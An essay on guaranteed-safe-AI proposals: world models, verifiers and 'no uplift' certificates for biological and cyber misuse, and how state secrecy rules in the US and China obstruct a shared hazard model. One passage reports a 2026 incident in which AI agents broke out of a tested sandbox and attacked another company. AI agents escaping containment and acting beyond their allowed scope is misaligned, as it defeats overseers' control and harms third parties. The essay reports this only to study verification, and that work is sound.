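# Classified knowledge of biological and cyber hazards as an obstacle to shared AI world models

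## What would a certificate that an AI gives no weapons or cyber uplift say?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research proposals for proving mathematically, rather than only testing, that an AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm. Any such proof depends on a formal description of the world in which the system acts. If the harm is help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, that description seems to need an account of how such attacks succeed, and states keep part of that knowledge secret. Supporters also hope that parties who distrust each other could rely on the same proofs. But a government might be able to convince a rival that its AI is safe only by disclosing information that its own laws forbid it to share.

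*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named and defined the family. It begins by arguing that developers look for dangerous behaviour mainly by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke it, and that a clean result may only mean the testers missed something. Evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT, but users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

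### The three parts and the definition that joins them

The proposal has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a guarantee. This guarantee, a checkable proof or probability bound, is the *certificate*.

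On the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, a guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that these three components produce together, under three conditions:

- The specification encodes the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.
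- The world model covers all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of allowing for too much.

An appendix defines this formally. The AI system is a policy π, which chooses actions based on what it has observed so far. The world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), which maps the current state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because the modeller often does not know the right probabilities. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result falls within the permissible range.

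The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker, and an estimate that converges on such a bound as the verifier gets more computing time is weaker still. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, and calls for level 8 or above.

### Why the world model carries the weight

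ψ(π, m) depends on the world model m, so a certificate holds only relative to m. If no pathogen ever infects anybody in m, for example, there is a valid proof that any AI system meets a biosafety specification relative to m.

Subtler mistakes in a world model also weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

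Critics object that the world is too complicated to model this well. The paper replies that every strategy for making AI safe depends on some assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That seems right, but making assumptions explicit also lets other people read them, which is a problem when they contain weapons knowledge.

Some specifications need very little world model. If a specification concerns only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, the verifier can ignore what happens afterwards. The paper's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Whether a chatbot's advice does harm, however, depends on many facts outside the conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a robust formal version of the requirement that a chatbot never give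 harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

Their biology example is of the outcome kind. An AI system screens genetic sequences before synthesis and must keep the risk of harmful applications below a conservative bound. The world model entry reads, in full, "The relationship between molecular structures and pathology." That covers a large share of biomedical science, including the parts that nobody wants to circulate. In a cyber example, an AI translates code from one programming language into another, and the world model includes a threat model, which describes what an attacker can and cannot do.

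### What an auditor can inspect

World models differ in how thoroughly a human can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues sort them into six levels by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | What a human auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | No separate object, only the data and the system itself |
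| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, case by case, but not its reasons |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have built |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated | Everything: human experts in the field audit the whole model |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | The proof of soundness, and the physics and data underneath |
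| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Only the specification and the proof |

(A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows for everything the detailed model allows, so that a guarantee proved in it carries over.)

Level 5 probably doesn't avoid the difficulty, even though it needs no facts about hazards. Almost any useful text would help an attacker in some possible world, so a system that passed would have to be nearly useless.

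Level 4 has the same problem. The paper concedes that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone must have measured.

A model of biological attack would therefore probably be at level 2 or 3. The level 2 check compares the learned model with models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature, so it works poorly for hazards that the open literature does not describe. At level 3, experts read the whole model, so an expert from a rival state would learn everything in it.

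People are a further complication, since an attack involves an attacker and nobody can predict attackers accurately. In the paper's approach, the world model can specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier then has to validate the specification for every one of them. This helps because the modeller no longer needs to predict what an attacker will do, but he still needs to know what an attacker could do.

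### Uplift as a comparison

*Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with an attack without the AI system. The comparison matters because much of what a language model can tell people about biology or computer security is also in libraries.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the idea of uplift, without defining it, when they borrow the AI Safety Levels of the developer Anthropic. On that scale, a system reaches the third level if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with "non-AI baselines" such as search engines and textbooks. Ammann makes a similar comparison in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, where one example specification caps the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual".

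Written out in words, a certificate of this kind might run as follows:

> Relative to world model M, for every attacker in class C and every way of using the system with up to N queries, the system adds at most p to the probability that an attack causes harm greater than H within T years.

Each letter stands for a decision. Class C might contain only amateurs or also trained scientists with a laboratory, and a system could pass for one group and fail for the other. Choosing p is a political decision about acceptable risk. It will almost certainly be above zero, because a competent general assistant saves time for anyone who reads, writes or programs, including attackers.

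The verifier needs the world model to estimate what an attacker could do with the system and what the attacker could do without it. The second estimate, the baseline, is easy to overlook, and it is a claim about what hostile people can already do. If another developer releases an equally capable model to the public, the baseline rises and the first system's measured uplift falls, even though the first system has not changed.

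### Why rivals would need a common model

A state could in principle write such certificates for its own use. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a state that takes precautions alone may still face the same hazards from other states' systems, and will have weakened its own AI industry. Dalrymple and colleagues present certificates as an answer to this kind of problem, comparing them to the inspections behind nuclear treaties, which let each party confirm that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes. Their argument assumes that all parties can audit what the certificate is based on.

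A few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, so neither government has to trust whoever found it. Both still have to trust the specification and the assumptions around it, and Ammann expects these to become the main things people have to trust as AI systems take over proving.

Suppose one government gives another a valid certificate but withholds the world model. The second government learns only that the system is safe relative to a model it has not seen. It cannot tell whether that model covers a given class of attack, or whether the first government's analysts left out a method they want to keep for themselves. If each side used its own private model instead, "no uplift" would mean something different to each, and an agreement that both sides' systems give none would have no fixed meaning. Rivals need a common model, or at least one that each has examined closely enough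 to know what is in it.

A shared world model would not be enough. The second government also needs reason to believe that the proof is about the system actually in use and not a less dangerous one, a point Ammann raises about proofs passed between organisations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) goes further, saying that trusted agreements will probably depend on being able to verify the entire stack of technology and procedures. It also warns that verification could reveal properties of an AI model that its developers had not known about, and so advance a rival's capabilities.

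These requirements conflict. The *hazard model*, the part of the world model that describes how a biological or cyber attack succeeds or fails, must be detailed for the certificate to exclude much, and the rival must be able to inspect it to believe the certificate. But a government that shares a detailed hazard model may give away secrets, and possibly a guide to the attacks it fears. If it withholds the model, the rival has no reason to rely on the certificate. If it removes the sensitive parts before sharing the model, the certificate may not cover the same attacks that made those parts sensitive.

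### Where the approach stands in 2026

As of October 2026, no developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) appears to have claimed such a certificate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current models and methods do not allow strong quantitative assurance about how frontier systems behave. Better automated provers may have made the verifier's work easier since then, but they do not supply facts about hazards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists provably safe AI as an option for states, with "medium" feasibility and a horizon of 3 to 15 years.

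Safeguarded AI, the programme behind Ammann's thesis, has moved away from its original goal. It belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has £59m of funding, and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple led it for almost three years. The original goal, set out in the programme's first thesis in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

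In late 2025 the agency cancelled an £18m strand that was to develop specialised machine learning for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had beaten his expectations, and that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would probably soon arrive by default. The agency then dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this to the pace of progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might stay out of open circulation.

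By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann (ARIA, 2026). In her thesis, published in May, she writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, and she focuses instead on making society more resilient.

ARIA is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, and on 4 September 2026 it opened a rolling call for more teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated threat models. Such proofs are useful, but proving how software behaves under attack is very different from proving what an attacker can learn from a language model.

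In the thesis, Ammann treats secrecy as an open problem. She wants ways to produce certificates that outsiders can check independently without seeing sensitive information. She points to zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and to confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data during processing. She adds that adapting such techniques to this problem needs further work.

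## Does proving that an AI gives no uplift require offensive knowledge?

The argument that it does is short:

1. A no-uplift certificate bounds the difference between what attackers can achieve with an AI system and what they can achieve without it.
2. To bound that difference, the verifier needs a world model that covers what an attack requires, how likely attackers are to manage each part unaided, and how much the system's answers would help them.
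3. A description of what an attack requires, and of which parts are hard, is offensive knowledge, because an attacker could plan with it.
4. So nobody can prove that a system gives no uplift without offensive knowledge.

If states keep the relevant part of that knowledge secret, nobody outside those states can produce the proof or fully check it.

The opening premise follows from the definition of uplift, but a developer could instead certify something simpler that makes uplift unlikely. The premise about the world model assumes that the specification concerns harm in the world, which may not be true. The claim that such a description is offensive knowledge is only partly true. Knowing that a step fails nine times in ten is much less dangerous than knowing how to make it work. Still, an attacker could use the failure rate to decide where to spend effort, and whoever estimated it probably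 knew a lot about the step.

So the answer depends on whether the developer's specification applies to outcomes in the world, the system's outputs, the actions the system may take, or the data it learns from.

### Outcomes in the world

In an invented example, an attacker must complete three steps. Each figure is the chance of completing a step, given that the earlier ones worked.

| | Without AI | With AI |
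|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Step 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Step 3 | q | q |
| Whole attack | 0.1q | 0.24q |

The AI system helps with the first two steps and makes no difference to the third, whose probability q is a state secret. Uplift is 0.24q − 0.1q = 0.14q. Suppose the specification allows an uplift of at most 0.02. The system then passes only if q is at most 0.02/0.14, or about 0.143. If q is 0.1, uplift is 0.014 and the system passes, but if q is 0.3, uplift is 0.042 and it fails.

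The AI system is the same in both cases. Its developer could measure the first two steps perfectly and still not know whether the system is safe enough, because that depends on a secret number about a step the system doesn't help with. The developer can't show that the system is safe enough unless somebody publishes a low enough upper bound on q.

One option is to limit the ratio instead of the difference. The attack is 2.4 times as likely to succeed with AI, whatever q is, so the system would pass if the permitted ratio were 3, and nobody would have to reveal the secret. But a ratio is a poor measure of danger, because the result is the same whether the attack almost never works or usually does.

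The ratio also depends on the assumption that the AI system doesn't help with step 3. To check that, evaluators would have to recognise such help, and most of them couldn't if the details of the step are secret. If the system raised the chance of completing step 3 from q to r, the ratio would be 2.4r/q, which depends on those secret details.

### The system's outputs

A developer can avoid needing much of this knowledge by specifying what the system may produce. Dalrymple and colleagues mention, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The verifier has to show that no input makes the machine assemble a sequence that is on a list, or that a fixed rule counts as too similar to one on the list. That proof involves software, hardware and string comparison, but no biology.

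The synthesiser's proof depends on a *hazard set*, a list of items that a system must not produce or help with. Compiling the list requires biological knowledge, because somebody has to decide which sequences are dangerous and which variants of them still count. If a government protects a secret by leaving out a sequence it knows is dangerous, the synthesiser may make that sequence while its certificate remains valid. Adding the sequence would tell everybody who can read the list that the government considers it dangerous.

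Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more ambitious screening example, in which the system must reject any sequence that "could be used" to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. Because "could be used" makes the specification about outcomes again, not just outputs, checking sequences against a list is no longer enough. The world model in that example therefore has to cover how molecular structure relates to disease.

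Text is harder to screen than DNA because a chatbot can express the same dangerous instruction in countless ways, and an attacker can split a request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. A developer could train a second AI model to flag dangerous text and then prove that the chatbot never releases anything flagged, but the flag is only a proxy for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it under optimisation, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Their warning is about optimisation by AI systems, but an attacker can also optimise against the flag by rephrasing a question until the answer gets through.

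### The actions it may take

A list of forbidden things doesn't block any hazard its writers leave out. A list of permitted things also blocks much that is harmless, but people may be able to write one without knowing anything about hazards.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and may do nothing except add to a library of formal facts. Someone who knows nothing about pathogens could prove that the agent stays within those limits. This is probably the clearest exception to the argument that proving an AI gives no uplift requires offensive knowledge.

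It is also narrow, because a chatbot's permitted action is to send text to a person, and any resulting harm happens after that. Even formal facts can be harmful. For example, a proof that some fast procedure breaks a widely used cipher would be very useful to attackers.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building such limits into hardware. Its "provable contracts" are secure devices that check whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. Its bioterrorism scenario has checks at every stage, on the chips that run AI programs, on DNA synthesis machines and on drones. Some of these checks need no hazard knowledge. For example, a chip can check whether a program carries a valid proof without any information about diseases. But the scenario also includes a biochemical design system that may release only designs that are "provably safe for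 humans", and proving that requires a model of human biology.

Computer security offers a better version of the idea. As Tegmark and Omohundro point out, it is easy to write a formal specification stating that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Nobody has to list known exploits in order to state this requirement or to prove it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, set out the logic:

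- "This program has an exploit" is a claim that something exists. A single working exploit settles it, and anyone can check the exploit by running it.
- "This program has no exploit" is a claim about every possible input. No finite list of passed tests settles it, and only a proof can.

Within the threat model, a proof of this second claim covers attacks that nobody has thought of and attacks that an intelligence agency has found and kept to itself. So the defender can prove a program safe without knowing any offensive secrets. This is possible because the defender has the program's code and the rules of its programming language, which together determine what the program does, whereas nobody has the equivalent for a human body.

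Unfortunately, that proof is about the target, not the AI system. If a program has no exploit, no chatbot can help anyone find one, but a chatbot may still give a great deal of uplift against the large amount of software that nobody has proved secure.

An incident that Kang and Kim discuss shows that limits on an AI system's own actions also need proof rather than testing. In July 2026 OpenAI ran agents on exploitation tasks with the usual production safeguards switched off, inside an isolated environment whose isolation it had tested and validated. The agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities, got out through the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Stating the rule that the agents must stay inside required no knowledge of any exploit, but enforcing it depended on software with flaws that OpenAI hadn't found.

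### The training data

A developer can also restrict what a system learns. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a theorem-proving agent that would train only on mathematics and computer science, so it would have no significant knowledge of the world outside those fields. This should keep it from learning virology, but would be less effective at keeping it from learning about cyberattacks, because the computer science literature includes a lot of computer security.

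The developer of a general-purpose model is more likely to start with everything and filter out the dangerous part, which somebody then has to define. A crude filter might remove all of virology. The developer can build it with little more than a library catalogue and without knowing the hazards, but the model becomes much less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. A precise filter removes only the passages that would help an attacker, so whoever builds it must know which passages those are, and anybody who obtains its criteria has a guide to them.

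A certificate based on either filter would cover only the training data. With trustworthy records of a training run, a developer could perhaps prove that the run included no document from some set. The model might still provide uplift, because it might infer a missing fact from the remaining data or find it with a search tool, or the user might supply the document. To prove no uplift, somebody would also have to show that the model can't recover what the filter removed, and people who don't know what was removed are badly placed to judge that.

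A filter looks even less useful for classified knowledge. Most of that knowledge was presumably never in public text, so the filter has little to remove. The concern is that a capable model will rediscover a secret from public sources, and removing documents that contain the secret would not prevent that.

Moving the specification away from outcomes reduces the hazard knowledge needed for the proof, but the certificate then covers less of what governments care about. A government that wants assurance about actual harm still needs a model of attacks.

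### A government's model of biological attack

The United States has built a model of this kind, though not for AI. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer-based assessment of the risk from the deliberate release of each of 28 biological agents. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, DHS took the method from nuclear reactor safety, where engineers break an accident down into a sequence of events and estimate the probability of each.

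The core of the model is an event tree. Each branching point is an event in the course of an attack, and each branch is a way the event might turn out. Some events are decisions by the attacker, and others are chances for the authorities to intervene. The tree has 17 stages, and a complete path through it is a scenario. To get the probability of a scenario, one multiplies the probabilities of its branches, each conditional on the branches before it:

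P(scenario) = P(b₁) × P(b₂ | b₁) × P(b₃ | b₁, b₂) × …

The model then combines the probability of each scenario with the deaths expected from it, and aggregates the results across all scenarios that involve a given agent. The three-step attack above is such a tree with a single path. To estimate uplift, a verifier would need two versions of the tree, one for attackers with the AI system and one for attackers without it.

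DHS had no record of past attacks from which to estimate thousands of probabilities, so it asked experts. For each branch, the experts gave a distribution of possible probabilities rather than a single number. The software drew a value from each distribution, solved the whole tree, and repeated this 500 times for each agent. In theory the tree for one agent could have up to 350 million paths, but many paths ended early, for example because the authorities intercepted the attack, and the largest tree in practice had 192,928 scenarios.

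The method is public, but many of the numbers are not. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) records that DHS originally classified its report as SECRET and declassified portions for a published review. In an unclassified description of a 2011 national risk assessment, DHS classifies all likelihood and impact estimates derived from its integrated terrorism assessment as SECRET//NOFORN, which forbids release to foreigners. The bioterrorism assessment is a component of that integrated assessment. A rival government can therefore study the structure of the tree but is not given a value for q.

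### What the reviewers found

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, did the review at the request of DHS. In its 2008 report, the committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. A more careful team would avoid some of those faults, but others would be a problem for anyone who tried to write a hazard model for a verifier.

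The most important criticism was that the model treated an attacker's choices as random events, with probabilities supplied by experts. The National Research Council accepted this approach for natural disasters but not for people who observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their aims. It argued that the probability of an attacker picking a certain course should be an output of the analysis, not an input.

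Suppose a certificate allows an uplift of at most 0.02. Experts expect 95% of attackers to take a familiar route, which succeeds 5% of the time with or without AI, and the other 5% to take an unfamiliar route, where AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 25%. Averaged over the experts' percentages, uplift is 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, so the system qualifies. But an attacker who always takes the best available route goes from a 5% chance of success to a 25% chance, an uplift of 0.20, which is ten times the limit.

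Parnell and colleagues, who served on the review committee, apply the same criticism to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, multiplied them, and concluded that the risk was insignificant. The mistake is treating deliberate choices as random, not multiplying probabilities.

To estimate how disease would spread, the DHS assessment used a standard epidemic model that divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. The National Research Council committee found that the model was more detailed than existing data could support for any pathogen on the list. It told DHS to make the model as simple as possible, consistent with existing knowledge.

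Finally, DHS had rescaled its results so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. It left the scaling factor out of its report, and the reviewers never learned it, so they could see that one agent ranked above another but not how large either risk was. According to the National Academies, the reviewers suspected a well-meant attempt to soften stark results. A ranking may help set priorities, but it can't be used to check whether a risk is below 0.02.

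DHS disputed some of this and accepted some of it, at least in general terms. It had received the draft for a formal security review, and it also wrote its own technical review (DHS, 2008). In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, DHS said publicly that it greatly valued the council's input and would incorporate what was credible and substantiated. By then it had released a 2008 edition of the assessment with some refinements, but Parnell and colleagues judged that none of them would change the committee's view of the method.

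### Could anyone write the model if nothing were secret?

The missing disease data suggest a more basic objection to the project, which is that nobody might be able to model these hazards well enough even if every government released its classified records.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. To predict from first principles whether a new virus will harm people, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a human body together over a long period. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity.

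Critics also object that existing proofs cover much less than people assume. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one of their examples, the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. The engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly according to its internal design, but none about the physical process of landing, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Human attackers add to the difficulty, because a chatbot's developer doesn't know who will read an answer or what that person will do with it.

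Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can and should include its own uncertainty. The model carries a distribution over possible worlds where the modeller can estimate probabilities. For things the modeller can't assign probabilities to, such as human behaviour, it uses *nondeterminism*, which means giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. The modeller can also describe machinery rigorously and people loosely within a single model.

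*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, develops this reply. The verifier needs a sound overapproximation, which is a model that may be vague but is never wrong. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't specify the temperature, but it can still be true and support a guarantee.

Nondeterminism addresses the committee's complaint about attackers well, because experts don't have to guess which route attackers will prefer. The verifier checks every route in the model, including the worst, so in the two-route example it would compute 0.20 rather than 0.012.

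It is a weaker answer to the lack of biological data, because a model vague enough to be sound may be too vague for any system to pass. If all anybody knows about q is that it lies between 0 and 1, uplift in the three-step attack could be as high as 0.14, and the system fails.

Uplift is also harder to bound than a temperature, because it is a difference. To be safe, the modeller has to overestimate what attackers can do with the AI system and underestimate what they can do without it. Suppose the figures for step 2 could each be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. Uplift could then be as high as (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1)q = 0.25q, and the system would pass only if q is at most 0.08, instead of 0.143.

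Monitoring doesn't solve the problem either. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes monitoring a deployed system and switching to a safer backup when observations don't match the model. That makes sense for a robot, whose errors show up quickly in its sensor data, but with biological weapons, the first observation that contradicts the model might be an outbreak.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans with high reliability. They argue that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to model it accurately enough to prove things about it. This may be right about an AI system that tries to seize control. It applies less well to misuse, because an attacker may be content with one success in ten attempts, and people often get things to work without an accurate model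 of why they work.

### Ignorance or secrecy

For biological outcomes, missing knowledge seems to be a more immediate obstacle than classification. DHS's classified assessment drew on dozens of biological weapons experts, but its reviewers found that the data for its disease models did not exist, so declassification could not provide that data.

Secrecy starts to matter when the modeller looks for bounds instead of exact figures. In the three-step example, the verifier only needs good evidence that q is below 0.143. If a state weapons programme once attempted step 3 many times and usually failed, that evidence exists and is probably classified. If nobody has ever attempted it, no archive contains that evidence. Secrecy and ignorance also make each other worse, because the 0.1 of doubt about step 2, which is due to ignorance alone, nearly halved the highest value of q that the verifier could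 tolerate.

For hazard sets and software flaws, the first obstacle is secrecy, because somebody already has the knowledge that the specification needs but won't share it. The people who keep a dangerous sequence off a public list know what it is, and whoever has found an exploit can show that it works by running it.

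## Which knowledge about biological and cyber hazards do states classify?

Classification is one of several reasons knowledge about attacks may be hard to get or share. Governments also control who receives some unclassified information, but some dangerous information is public. Attackers also need skills that nobody has written down.

### Four kinds of knowledge

| Kind | Who limits its spread | Biological example | Cyber example |
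|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | A state, by law, on grounds of national security | Which threats a country's vaccines would fail to stop | A software flaw that an intelligence agency keeps for its own use |
| Information under export or access control | A state that requires licences, or an owner who vets users | Unpublished production methods for pathogens on a control list | Unpublished technology behind certain intrusion tools |
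| Public but hazardous information | Nobody, apart from authors and editors who hold back | A journal article that would also help an attacker | A published flaw that many users haven't patched |
| Tacit skill | Nobody, since people learn it by practice | Getting a delicate laboratory procedure to work reliably | Judging where a large program is likely to be weak |

The third row is the clearest case of an *information hazard*, a risk from spreading true information, whether or not it is classified. Scientists sometimes manage this risk themselves. In August 2002, the American Society for Microbiology began screening papers submitted to its journals for information that people could misuse, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy.

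Tacit skill is the hardest kind of knowledge to put into a hazard model. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but it lacked this skill, and its attempts at biological attack failed. Although a model can't contain the skill itself, it can include the rate at which people with a given training succeed at a given task, and a government that has measured this rate can classify it.

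### What American officials may classify

The main American rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which federal regulations still cited in July 2026. Officials may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The person who classifies it has the legal authority to do so.
- The government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
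- The information belongs to one of eight categories.
- Its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way that the official can identify or describe.

One of the eight categories is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons. Another is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure relating to national security. This category covers weaknesses in a military network, and probably also gaps in a country's defences against a deliberate epidemic. A third covers intelligence methods and cryptology, and probably includes many of the government's hacking tools.

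Because of the ownership condition, officials generally can't use the order to classify a discovery that an AI developer makes with its own money, however dangerous it is. They can classify the same discovery if the developer makes it under a government contract. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Under a separate law, officials can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if the invention was privately funded.

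Much of biology is unclassified. Officials must not classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security, and they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it.

But they may classify a compilation of unclassified items, provided it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the separate items don't reveal. A hazard model consists largely of such relationships. Even if every probability in an event tree like the one DHS built came from a published article, the finished tree would show which route through an attack is most likely to work.

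A reasonable objection to this rule is that if combining pieces of information reveals a secret, perhaps officials should have classified some of the pieces. That is good advice for a weapons programme, which produces many of its own pieces, but it doesn't help much in biology, where the pieces come from journals all over the world and no government can recall them.

Under the Obama administration's order, officials also presume that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information would damage national security. They must protect the information at least as strictly as the supplying government requires. If China gave the United States a hazard model in confidence, American officials couldn't simply pass it to uncleared scientists for checking. A model that two governments share secretly would therefore get much less scrutiny than a published one.

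When American officials classify information, they normally have to set a date within 25 years for declassifying it, but they may keep key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction secret for longer. Some results from the offensive biological programme that the United States ended in 1969 may therefore still be classified.

### Nuclear information is secret from the start

Nuclear weapons have stricter rules, set by an act of Congress rather than a presidential order. According to *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a Department of Energy booklet, Congress acted because people saw these weapons as so uniquely destructive that slowing their spread required extraordinary measures.

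The Atomic Energy Act created a category called *Restricted Data*. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on the production of the special nuclear material used in them, unless the government has declassified the data or removed them from the category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information of this kind is classified until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides otherwise. Lawyers often call such information "born secret". The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can also classify work that people did privately, without a government contract.

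Congress has passed no equivalent of its nuclear secrecy law for biology or computer security. If a company built a detailed nuclear hazard model on its own, the government might be able to make it secret, but officials would usually have no power to classify a biological model built the same way. The nuclear regulations even list biology and medicine among the basic sciences that officials presume unclassified.

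The nuclear regulations are also stricter about compilations, and let officials classify a large collection of unclassified items because of its "selection, arrangement, or completeness". Officials never mark individual parts of such a document as secret, so an editor can't make it safe by deleting the marked paragraphs. Anyone preparing a public version of a hazard model would have a similar problem, because removing a few sensitive entries might leave the dangerous relationships in place.

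People with access to Restricted Data must also follow a no-comment rule. If they think something in the open literature is secret, they must not confirm its classification or its accuracy, because a comment could do more damage than the publication. By the same reasoning, a cleared expert could not tell an uncleared AI developer whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons was right.

### Information that is unclassified but controlled

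American export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. They cover some unpublished technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and biological equipment. They also cover some technology for intrusion software, with exceptions for reporting flaws or responding to attacks. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export.

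These controls differ from classification in how they treat publication. The Commerce Department's rules generally exempt lawfully published information and the results of research that scientists intend to publish. A leak doesn't automatically declassify a secret.

An American laboratory might therefore need a licence to send an unclassified, unpublished hazard model to one Chinese institute for checking, but not to publish it for the whole world. If the model is too dangerous to publish, the laboratory has to ask the government for permission to share it.

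Access controls are narrower still, because they mainly restrict who can handle pathogens. American laboratories must register with the government before they work with certain pathogens, and their staff must pass background checks. A scientist who has not passed a check may read the published literature on the same pathogens.

### China's secrecy law

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, and science and technology, among other fields. The national secrecy authority can designate further matters as secret. An outsider would therefore find it harder to predict what counts as secret in China than under the American order, which has a fixed list of categories.

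The 2024 revision also contains something close to a compilation rule, which requires state bodies to protect data that become state secrets when combined or linked. A Chinese institute that assembled a biological hazard model from open sources could unknowingly create a state secret, as could an American government laboratory. Two governments could therefore each hold a secret model made mostly from the same published articles.

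### Whether to disclose a software flaw

When an American agency finds a software flaw that isn't public, the government can either tell the vendor, who can fix it, or keep it secret for use in espionage, policing or attack. The United States Government (2017) published a charter for making this choice, which gives priority to disclosure unless there is a demonstrable overriding interest in using the flaw. Representatives of several agencies weigh the arguments, and every year they reconsider each flaw they have kept secret. Agreements with foreign partners or contractors can prevent the government from disclosing some flaws.

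Since September 2021, China has required any company that learns of a flaw in its network product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. People who find flaws may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. The Chinese state can therefore learn of many flaws before anybody has fixed them. It does not appear to have published an equivalent of the American charter, which explains when US agencies may keep flaws secret and use them.

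These rules make it harder for researchers in the two countries to compile a shared hazard set of unpatched flaws. American agencies would have to disclose flaws they had decided to keep secret, and Chinese researchers would break the law by giving unpublished flaws to any foreign partner other than the product's maker.

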